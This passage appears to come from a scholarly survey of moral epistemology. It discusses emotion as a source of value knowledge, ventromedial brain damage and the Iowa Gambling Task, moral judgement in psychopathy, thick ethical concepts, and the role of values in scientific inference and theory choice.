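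Bad training, in which people are rewarded for the wrong things, is a different problem. A community may reward its members for despising outsiders, and those who learn best will despise them most. Greene says that when the intuitions of two groups conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. He thinks intuitions deal fairly well with conflicts between selfishness and cooperation inside a group, but badly with conflicts between groups. Railton's main example is a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, abandons her usual detached manner and wins by speaking from the heart. Greene imagines an even more sensitive prosecutor who plays on the jurors' prejudices and gets an innocent man convicted.

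Railton grants that affective learning is only as good as the experience behind it, but adds that it can also correct prejudice. Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage, and he thinks much of this change came from getting to know gay relatives and colleagues. Greene agrees, but suspects that this case is unusual, because families that disapprove of homosexuality can have gay children, whereas white parents with racial prejudices don't unexpectedly have a black child.

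*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues more generally that even if moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, philosophers may not rely on them without giving reasons to think they are trustworthy. This seems right, since people on opposite sides of a moral dispute can have equally good learning systems. A chess expert's feeling that a move is good deserves trust partly because she has lost many games after making bad moves. Greene cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. Someone who has treated outsiders unjustly all his life may never have received any feedback that this was unjust.

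### Emotion and the four tests

How emotion fares as a cognitive faculty depends on which of these theories is right.

| Account | Represents? | Can err? | Responds to evidence? | Can yield knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily feeling (James) | Not value | No | No | No |
| Correct love and hate (Brentano) | By being for or against something | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, if experiencing love as correct is reliable |
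| Feeling of value (Scheler) | Yes | Yes, through blindness to values | Not clearly | Yes |
| Perception of value (Döring, Tappolet) | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Yes, if the emotion is reliable |
| Attitude that apprehends value (Deonna and Teroni) | By taking something to be offensive, dangerous and so on | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the emotion is reliable |
| Response to value (Müller) | By acknowledging a value | Yes | Yes | No, the knowledge comes first |
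| Learned evaluation (Railton) | Yes, as expected reward | Yes | Yes | Of reward, and perhaps of value |

The evidence test is a problem for the perceptual theory, because its defenders emphasise that fear can persist against the evidence. They can reply that sight passes the test even though the Müller-Lyer lines always look unequal. The viewer can measure the lines and correct her belief, and Fiona can do the same about frogs. But the viewer reads the ruler by sight, the same faculty that produced the illusion, whereas Fiona corrects her fear by studying frogs, not by having further emotions about them. Railton's account fits the test better, because on his view the affective system can revise its own evaluations.

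### Expected reward and value

Railton's account passes the knowledge test only if learning what to expect is a way of learning what is valuable. Greene gives a case in which it isn't. A rat's favourite food contains a poison that the rat cannot detect and that will eventually kill it. The rat enjoys every meal as much as it expected to, so it has no prediction errors to learn from and goes on eating. A model-based rat would make the same mistake unless its model included the poison.

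The teacher example shows that missing information is only part of the problem. Suppose she enjoys humiliating children, so that she experiences the pupil's tears as 6 instead of −6. The equation is the same, but her evaluation now rises from 4 to 4.4 and then towards 6. She is right about what will happen and how much she will enjoy it. Prediction errors correct her expectations about reward without correcting what she finds rewarding.

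Railton would say that a teacher with normal empathy would find the child's distress unpleasant, and that a teacher who ignored it would fail his criteria for moral learning. Both points are reasonable, but the idea that harm to others matters is already built into his criteria and doesn't come from the equation. The equation explains how someone who minds other people's pain could learn which actions cause it, but not why she ought to mind.

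A subjectivist can link reward and value more closely by defining value as what people would find rewarding under ideal conditions, much as Lewis defined it as what they would desire to desire. But the reward someone actually expects is still only evidence of value, and the rat shows how poor that evidence can be. A realist needs some reason to think that what people find rewarding matches what is good independently of them. Natural selection shaped what people find rewarding, so Street's dilemma applies to that match too.

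## Value judgement after brain injury and in psychopathy

If people recognise value through emotion, people with impaired emotions should be bad at recognising it. Researchers have looked for such people among patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and among people with psychopathy.

How well people with brain injuries or psychopathy judge value depends on which ability a researcher tests. One man may be able to state the norm that it is wrong to humiliate people but fail to apply it to a new case, because it doesn't occur to him that his joke about a colleague's stammer would humiliate her. Another may be able to apply norms and yet make choices that ruin his own life. A third may see that the joke would be cruel but feel no urge to keep it to himself. Much of the disagreement about these patients comes from treating evidence about one of these abilities as evidence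 about another.

### The patient EVR

Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount that EVR was prudent and responsible until the age of 35, when an operation to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985. He had been a successful accountant, but according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he went through two divorces in the two years after the operation, drifted from job to job and went bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours. *Economic and social values in the brain* adds that he would discuss each one's seating plan and menu.

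His intelligence and memory were still above average. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested his social reasoning in 1991, it seemed normal too. He could think of several ways to handle an awkward situation and predict the results of each. He also reasoned as well as most adults about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs. But after listing plenty of options in one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

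EVR could therefore state norms and apply them, at least when somebody described the case to him. In a real business meeting, he would have had to notice for himself that his partner was being evasive. Some evidence suggests that patients like him miss such things. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage higher up and further to the side, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group was worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone with this problem could know every norm and still misapply many of them because he doesn't notice when people are upset.

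### Damasio's somatic markers

Damasio thought the cause lay elsewhere. EVR and similar patients expressed and felt much less emotion than before, and Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposed that this was why they decided so badly. On his account, emotion helps a healthy person to decide as follows:

1. A woman lends money to a charming acquaintance, loses it and feels sick. Her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
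2. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the link brings back the bodily state. Sometimes her body really changes, and sometimes her brain only represents the change.
3. This state, the somatic marker, marks the loan as bad. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may bias her without her noticing.
4. She drops the option or treats it with suspicion, and reasons about the few that remain.

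All the options would seem about equally good to a person without markers. He would have to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and takes little account of past experience, or pick one on impulse. This fits fairly well with how EVR spent evenings choosing restaurants.

Damasio's group tested part of the account by measuring skin conductance, which rises slightly when a person becomes aroused and sweats. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to a loud noise, so their bodies could still react. But unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, they showed no response to pictures of mutilated bodies or social disasters, where the reaction depends on what the picture means.

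### The Iowa Gambling Task

Since EVR passed most laboratory tests, the Iowa group needed one that he would fail. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game, later known as the Iowa Gambling Task, in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without being told how long the game will last. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty.

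| Deck | Win per card | Won in ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | Five | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | One | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $500 | Five | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $500 | One | $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, 100 cards from A or B would lose a player $2,500, and 100 cards from C or D would win $2,500. The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and settled on C and D about halfway through. The six patients with ventromedial damage kept playing mostly from A and B until they had lost the loan and had to borrow more.

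In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the same group recorded players' skin conductance and asked them at intervals what they knew about the game. There were ten healthy players and six patients, according to *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005). The healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and to prefer the good decks, while they still said they had no idea what was going on. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th, though three of the ten played well without ever being able to explain it. None of the patients began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and three of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which they were.

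The experimenters concluded that unconscious biases guide people before they know which choice is better, and that without these biases, knowing may not be enough to make them choose well.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The Iowa group had asked only open questions, such as what players knew and felt about the game, and a player who half suspects deck B may not mention it. So Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. It asked them to rate each deck, estimate what it would win or lose, and name the deck they would pick if they could not switch. Another 20 students answered the original open questions.

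With the open questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the original study's statistically significant results. With the questionnaire, most students showed at the first set of questions that they already knew of a good deck, meaning one of the two that had so far paid that student best. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. One exception seems to have been playing at random, and another could explain in words what she got wrong in numbers. Maia and McClelland also point out that the preference for good decks before any hunch was not statistically significant in the original 1997 study.

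This removes the best evidence that feeling comes before knowledge in the game. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that it doesn't show the students chose because of what they consciously knew. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) later measured knowledge and skin conductance in the same players. They found that learning followed knowledge rather than a difference in skin conductance between good and bad decks.

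The warning response may have little to do with which decks are bad. In the original game, the bad decks also have more variable payoffs. When other researchers made a version in which the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing the good decks but kept choosing them. The Iowa group suggested that the response could mark good prospects as well as bad ones. If so, players need some other way to distinguish good prospects from bad.

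Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that Maia and McClelland have attacked a claim that the hypothesis doesn't depend on. The hypothesis's central claim is that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not they also know what they are doing. They think the important evidence comes from patients who know which decks are bad and choose them anyway. Those patients had no warning response, which suggests that knowledge alone doesn't produce it.

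Maia and McClelland answer that the damage could have disconnected what the patients knew from both their behaviour and their sweating. They think the patients have trouble with reversal learning, which means changing a habit once it stops being rewarded. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, so the bad decks look best at the start. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. The long-run payoffs hadn't changed, so this is strong evidence that the patients can take account of long-run results. Bechara and colleagues answer that stopping a habit also requires an emotional signal. That may be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to distinguish from the reversal-learning explanation. They add that patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck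 after a loss, but go back to it sooner.

The sample was also very small. In the 1997 experiment, only three of the six patients came to understand the game correctly, and they still chose badly. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who would reach that understanding runs from about 12% to 88%. Bad play isn't a reliable sign of missing emotion either. Dunn and colleagues note that in two later studies by the Iowa group, 31% and 37% of healthy players did as badly as the patients. Patients with damage to the outer part of the frontal lobes also fail the task, perhaps because they can't keep track of the decks. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is elegant but needs more support.

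### Preferences and dilemmas

Fellows and Farah reported a simpler test, without gambling, in 2007. They asked 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy people which of two things they preferred, over many pairs. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, but plums to apples, has inconsistent preferences. Patients with ventromedial damage gave more inconsistent answers than healthy people did, but patients with frontal damage elsewhere did not. The task involved no uncertainty and no earlier habit to unlearn, so a problem with reversal learning is a poor explanation. The damage seems to disturb the comparison of values itself. If a person's preferences determine what is good for him, as subjectivists hold, it is unclear what is good for someone whose preferences are circular.

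On other tasks, the same damage can look like an advantage. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* compared 33 healthy people with 17 patients who had damage to the middle of the frontal lobes, only one of whom had it on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was likelier to win and then bet on it. Irrelevant things, such as the size of the previous bet, influenced the patients' bets less than those of healthy people. So damage to this part of the brain doesn't always make people choose worse.

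In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 with none. The three groups gave similar answers in most cases, and all rejected acts such as abandoning a newborn baby to avoid the trouble of raising it. But the ventromedial patients were much more willing to say that one should harm someone directly to save more people, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding. A review of later work, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, describes the same pattern and adds that the patients decide faster and sweat less in these cases.

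These results suggest that emotion influences some moral verdicts, but they don't show whether it improves them. A utilitarian, who thinks one should save the larger number, could say that the injury removed a bias. The review also reports that the patients tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they are unusually lenient towards somebody who tries to harm a person and fails. Most people would call that a mistake. But it may come from difficulty in thinking about other people's minds, and when a patient has both that difficulty and blunted emotions, we can't tell which is responsible.

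The patients also still have emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, apparently because they react more strongly to unfairness. They also sweat normally when they lose money in the gambling task. EVR must have had preferences about restaurants, since he spent two hours on them. No patient in these studies lacked emotions or values altogether, so the studies can't show how someone without them would reason.

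### Moral judgement in psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a callous lack of empathy, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Doctors have long thought that psychopaths might be blind to morality in some way.

In 1995 James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, using a task that psychologists had developed for children. Most children think that hitting another child and talking in class are both wrong, but they say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it and hitting would not. Blair read stories about both kinds of act to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in high-security hospitals. The other patients made the distinction as children do, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

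But they treated conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking a convention would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that they would treat moral rules as mere conventions. He suggested that these men wanted to show that they had reformed. If so, their answers reveal little about whether they could tell moral rules from conventions.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test in which prisoners could not make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners identified those acts.

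*Psychopaths and blame* objects that this later format makes the task easier, because it tells people how many acts belong in each group. It reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers. A clever prisoner could sort the acts by recalling how other people talk about them, much as a colour-blind man can learn to call postboxes red. The paper also notes that prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Blair's format lets people answer strategically, and the later format helps them find the right answers. Neither shows whether a psychopath would notice unprompted that he was wronging somebody.

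Larger bodies of evidence suggest that the difference in moral judgement is small. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Even a correlation of 0.2 would mean that psychopathy accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's answers. Total scores may hide links between moral decisions and separate parts of the psychopathy checklist, though. In a study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both* found such links but no meaningful link with the total score. Its subtitle indicates that the links ran in opposite directions, so they could cancel out in the total.

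*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separated two questions that earlier studies had often treated as one. It asked 102 students whether it would be acceptable to do something terrible for a good result, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is what one would expect if psychopathy mostly affects whether people are moved by their moral judgements. However, few of the students can have been psychopaths, and their questionnaire answers may not match what they would actually do.

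However, some evidence suggests that knowledge of norms may not be wholly intact in people high in psychopathy. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

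### Do moral judgements always motivate?

Philosophers had usually argued about motivational internalism with imaginary amoralists. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational* (2003), Adina Roskies proposed that patients with ventromedial damage are real ones. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If internalism is true, everyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
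2. Patients with ventromedial damage sincerely make such judgements.
3. They sometimes have no motivation to act on them.
4. So internalism is false.

Internalists could retreat to the version restricted to normal or rational people, but Roskies replies that it is then too weak to be interesting.

Michael Cholbi rejected premise 2 and denied that the patients have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that, given his own commitments, Cholbi can't explain the patients' behaviour without supposing that they have such beliefs. Her argument seems stronger. EVR learned his moral vocabulary while healthy and went on using it correctly after surgery. It would be odd to say that he no longer understood the word "wrong" when he could still reason with it as well as anyone else.

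Premise 3 is much weaker. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* explains, even strong internalists allow that self-interest may override the motivation. A patient who does what he judges wrong is therefore a counterexample only if he had no inclination at all to do otherwise. Roskies relies on the missing skin response, but that measures arousal, which can be absent when someone is motivated. A man who gets up every morning to feed his neighbour's cat is motivated to do so, but he probably isn't sweating. The patients' lack of response to pictures of mutilation also doesn't show what happens when they judge that they themselves ought to do something. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued in 2008 that internalism is about a person's verdict on what to do in the situation he is in, whereas researchers had mostly recorded the patients' views about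 hypothetical cases. EVR's bad choices mainly harmed himself, and nobody seems to have recorded whether he thought at the time that they were wrong.

The evidence therefore makes it more plausible that moral judgement and motivation can separate, but doesn't prove it. It is even less relevant to restricted versions of internalism. If the claim is only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational, it doesn't apply to a man who knows that deck B is ruining him and chooses it again. Roskies may be right that restricting the claim to normal people makes it uninteresting, but restricting it to rational people doesn't, because it still implies that anyone unmoved by their own moral judgement is failing to meet a standard of reason.

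An internalist can also say that EVR's judgements count as moral only because they used to move him. Someone who had never cared about right and wrong would then be merely repeating other people's words. Psychopaths are a better test of this version, since many of them have had shallow emotions from childhood. This internalist would expect to find the clever prisoner who sorts wrongs by remembering how others talk, but no experiment has yet distinguished him from a prisoner who understands perfectly well and doesn't care. Neurologists have described two adults who suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old and who, unlike EVR, reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children. Perhaps people need normal emotions to acquire moral understanding but can keep much of it if they later lose those emotions. But there were only two patients, and brain damage in infancy can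 disrupt learning in many ways unrelated to emotion.

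## Values in description and inquiry

EVR had learned words such as "cruel" before his injury. Some philosophers think that nobody could learn such words without at some point sharing the concern behind them. If they are right, anyone who describes a remark as cruel relies on an evaluative outlook even to say what happened. Other philosophers argue that nobody could settle even plain questions of fact, such as whether a drug is safe, without relying on values.

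### Thick concepts

"Cruel", "brave", "selfish" and "rude" express what Bernard Williams, in 1985, called thick concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, thick concepts somehow combine evaluation with non-evaluative description, while thin ones, such as good, bad, right and wrong, do little except evaluate. If Ruth hears only that her neighbour did something bad, she can't tell whether he robbed a bank or forgot his wife's birthday. If she hears that it was cruel, she can guess that somebody suffered and that he wanted this or didn't care.

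Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that thick concepts allow the move from "is" to "ought" that Hume found unexplained. On her view, a man who causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude, and to call him rude is to condemn him, so a condemnation follows from a fact. A reply that goes back to R. M. Hare works best with a word whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". By Foot's reasoning, a burlesque show is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in at least one way. But a woman who enjoys burlesque can agree that the show is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad in any way, without contradicting herself. She might even call it lewd and add that there is nothing wrong with that. If she can, the condemnation doesn't follow from the facts about the show, and perhaps it doesn't follow in the case of "rude" either.

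John McDowell's argument, from 1981, does not depend on deriving values from facts. He was attacking non-cognitivists who think that a word like "cruel" picks out certain acts by a neutral description and adds an attitude towards them. Applied to "cruel", his argument runs as follows:

1. If "cruel" consisted of a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts, plus an attitude, then an outsider who did not understand the attitude could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases.
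2. No such outsider could do this.
3. So "cruel" does not consist of these two parts.

McDowell's outsider can't imagine how chastity looks to people who value it, and so can't predict what they will call chaste. An anthropologist who thinks chastity is pointless can still do both, so disagreeing with a value isn't enough to make someone an outsider in this sense.

Suppose an outsider records acts that people call cruel, describing each in neutral terms, and concludes that cruelty means causing great pain. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, points out that surgeons caused great pain before there were anaesthetics and usually weren't cruel. He also notes that someone who leads a gifted young person into debauchery to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. The outsider could add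 that a cruel person harms others deliberately and not for their own good. But that definition would make a judge cruel for sending a burglar to prison. Each correction deals with the cases the outsider has already seen, but he can't tell what the next one should be because he doesn't see what people mind about cruelty.

Putnam argues against the idea that facts and values belong to separate realms. A historian who writes that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion is explaining an event, but she needs an evaluative outlook to identify the cruelties. Putnam thinks Mackie missed this when he treated an act's cruelty as a plain natural fact and found only its wrongness mysterious. Using the word "brave" correctly also takes an evaluative outlook. Someone who thought it meant only being unafraid to risk life and limb would wrongly call a man brave for running into a burning house to fetch his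 umbrella.

Hare thought people could apply some of these words without evaluating anything. He described a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher told him that this was rude, the boy cheerfully agreed with his victim that it was. Putnam replies that the boy could have meant that it is sometimes right to be rude to people who deserve it. That remark is worth making only because rudeness normally counts against an act, whereas nobody needs to be told that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant. Putnam also denies that people must be moved by every value they recognise. Someone who can at least imagine the point of view from which cruelty matters may know that an act is cruel and do it anyway.

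### Whether the evaluation can be separated

Simon Blackburn accepts that an outsider would go wrong, but doesn't think this is a problem for non-cognitivists. Väyrynen explains in *Shapelessness in Context* that non-cognitivists need not hold that language settles which natural features deserve which attitude. Blackburn wrote in 1984 that working this out "means moralizing, and bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". If "cruel" expresses disapproval of certain ways of treating people, the outsider has to predict what others will disapprove of in order to predict where they will apply the word, which he can't do without understanding their disapproval.

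A group of old friends may laugh at a pun, a politician's hat and a long silence on the telephone, and a stranger who doesn't share their sense of humour may never find what these have in common. This doesn't show that the friends are detecting a special property, because the examples may have nothing in common except that they make these people laugh.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka show in more detail how a thick concept could have distinct parts even though an outsider couldn't apply it. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The man with the umbrella doesn't meet this definition, because an umbrella isn't worth burning to death for. Applying the definition requires judging which goals are good and how good they are, so a neutral description isn't enough. But the definition uses only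 "good", "evil" and ordinary descriptive words. This undermines McDowell's first premise, because a concept can have separate evaluative and descriptive parts without the descriptive part alone determining where it applies. *Disentangling the thick concept argument* (2007) similarly concludes that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must believe.

McDowell's defenders can make a stronger claim, that cruel acts have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms, however much they investigated. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for this in the literature. He also argues that if evaluative words lack a neutral pattern, many other words probably do too. Perhaps nothing unites all pains except that they are pains, since the nervous systems of people and octopuses are so different. That wouldn't make "pain" an evaluative word, so we could learn little about value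 in particular from the lack of a neutral pattern behind "cruel".

Blackburn also thinks we need to separate a concept's descriptive and evaluative parts to criticise it. He says that men who call adult women "cute" are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile and unthreatening appearance. A critic wants to say that some women do look like this but that it is no reason to admire them, which is hard to say if the description and the admiration are inseparable. Defenders of inseparability can answer that "cute" still implies something general about appearance, and that a critic can deny that any appearance of that kind deserves admiration.

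In other work, Väyrynen questions whether the evaluation belongs to the meaning of thick words. He thinks someone who calls a show lewd asserts only that it fits a certain description, and takes it for granted that things of that kind tend to be bad. Listeners pick up this assumption because they know most people who use the word share it.

His evidence comes from how people talk. Those who reject traditional sexual morality don't like to say "Isolde is chaste". But they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask whether she is, or to say "if Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". None of these other sentences states that she is chaste. If approval were part of what speakers state when they call someone chaste, these sentences shouldn't convey it, just as asking "is it raining?" doesn't state that it is raining. Background assumptions, however, can remain in a question. Someone who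 asks "Have you stopped smoking?" still assumes that the person smoked. People can also set the usual evaluation aside. Matti Eklund imagines someone complaining that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hoping that it will be lewd next year.

The obvious counterexample is that "it was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a contradiction, as one would expect if badness is part of what "cruel" means. Väyrynen can say that it sounds odd because the speaker takes something for granted and immediately denies it. Brent Kyle, who defends the usual view, explains the evidence about "chaste" by arguing that someone who thinks sexual restraint is never good in itself should conclude that nobody is chaste, and so should avoid any sentence that treats Isolde's chastity as a real possibility.

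Väyrynen's account is convincing for "chaste" and "lewd", because many people use or avoid these words while rejecting the values behind them. It is harder to test on "cruel", since few people think cruelty is fine. Even if he is right, the meaning of "brave" can still include some evaluation. A speaker can withhold the praise that usually goes with the word, but she still has to judge whether the goal was worth the risk. So some descriptions do depend on evaluation, but a non-cognitivist can accept this and say that the judgement about what is worth the risk expresses an attitude.

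Thick concepts also complicate the test of knowledge. Williams imagined a traditional society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether their way of life is good. He thought they could know that something falls under one of their concepts, and that if they began to reflect, they might give up the concept and lose the knowledge. For example, a woman in a strict nineteenth-century village may have known which of her neighbours were chaste. Her great-granddaughter, who never uses the word, need not think the woman was wrong about any of them. The great-granddaughter doubts whether chastity was worth caring about, and knowing who was chaste doesn't answer that.

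### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

A person could avoid thick words and reason only about whether a substance is poisonous or a bridge will hold. Richard Rudner argued that values would still come in. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, sets aside the familiar points that scientists choose which problems to study and have personal biases, because critics can say that neither is part of scientific method. His own argument concerns the method itself:

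1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. We should want to be much surer about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

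The standard for approving a drug depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that approving an unsafe drug carries a loss of 9, withholding a safe one carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry no loss. If *p* is the probability that the drug is safe, the expected loss is 9 × (1 − *p*) for approving it and *p* for withholding it.

| Probability that the drug is safe | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of withholding | Better decision |
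|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.80 | Withhold |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Approve |

Approving is better only when *p* exceeds 0.9. In general, the threshold is the loss from wrongly approving divided by the sum of the two losses. If the drug is the only hope for dying patients, the loss from wrongly withholding it might also be 9, and the threshold falls to 0.5 even though the laboratory results are the same.

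In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from the same considerations. He argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but should report their probabilities and let the people who act on them apply their own values. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is 95% likely to be free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children may need a probability of 99%, while a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys may need only 80%. Accepting the hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus would be wrong for the doctor's purpose, and rejecting it would be wrong for the vet's. A scientific law is relevant to countless decisions, so no single threshold could suit them all.

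Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95, and so has decided that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replies that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities, or any others. This answer is consistent, because a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about how confident to be. But it doesn't explain how a scientist could tell the doctor anything, since publishing a figure commits her to it. Jeffrey admits that his view has serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it doesn't resemble science as we know it, since physics textbooks simply list Maxwell's equations as laws.

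Scientists also make many decisions before they have a probability to report. A pathologist testing whether a chemical causes cancer in rats may have to decide whether blurred slides show tumours. If she counts the doubtful ones as tumours, the chemical will look more dangerous. She could assign a probability to every slide, but she would still have to decide when a slide was too damaged to use and when to stop checking. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers had tried to keep values out of the justification of theories and found that they couldn't do so completely. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results. If an adviser can report only "likely" or "very likely" and her confidence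 lies in between, she has to consider which error would be worse.

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (2021), John Norton objects that this isn't science in the narrow sense. He argues that people make these ethical judgements as members of society, when they publish safety manuals or advise officials. Most hypotheses, such as that electrons have a spin of one half, have no obvious human consequences. His objection seems right about how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Doubling the harm from a mistake would not change how likely the drug is to be safe. But scientists could do little research without deciding when to stop testing, what to report and what to rely on in the next experiment.

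Rudner's argument establishes that inquirers need some way of ranking mistakes, but the ranking need not be a good one. A poisoner testing whether a dose is undetectable also has to decide when he is sure enough. If being caught would be nine times as bad for him as giving up a plan that would have worked, then by the same formula the drug regulator uses, he should go ahead only when he is more than 90% sure.

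### Choosing between theories

Astronomers chose between two accounts of the planets when nobody's life depended on the answer, so the harm from a mistake can't explain how they chose. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, considered such choices in a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He listed five characteristics of a good theory: it is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in suggesting new discoveries.

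Kuhn thinks that scientists share these criteria but can still disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's theory, which put the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time needed a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. Simplicity favoured Copernicus if it meant using fewer circles to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, but not if it meant making their positions easier to calculate. Rival theories can also be accurate about different things. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which mattered more.

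Kuhn concludes that the criteria work like values, which influence a choice without determining it. Samir Okasha uses Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that the problem is worse. Suppose three theories rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for simplicity, and C, A, B for scope. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so following the majority of criteria doesn't produce a ranking. Arrow's theorem implies that, given some plausible conditions, no other rule for combining such rankings will always work either. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* uses Kuhn's claims about subjective elements to answer Okasha. Scientists can also avoid Arrow's result if they can say how much simpler or more accurate one theory is, and how much accuracy a gain in simplicity is worth, though they are then weighing the criteria,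 as Kuhn said.

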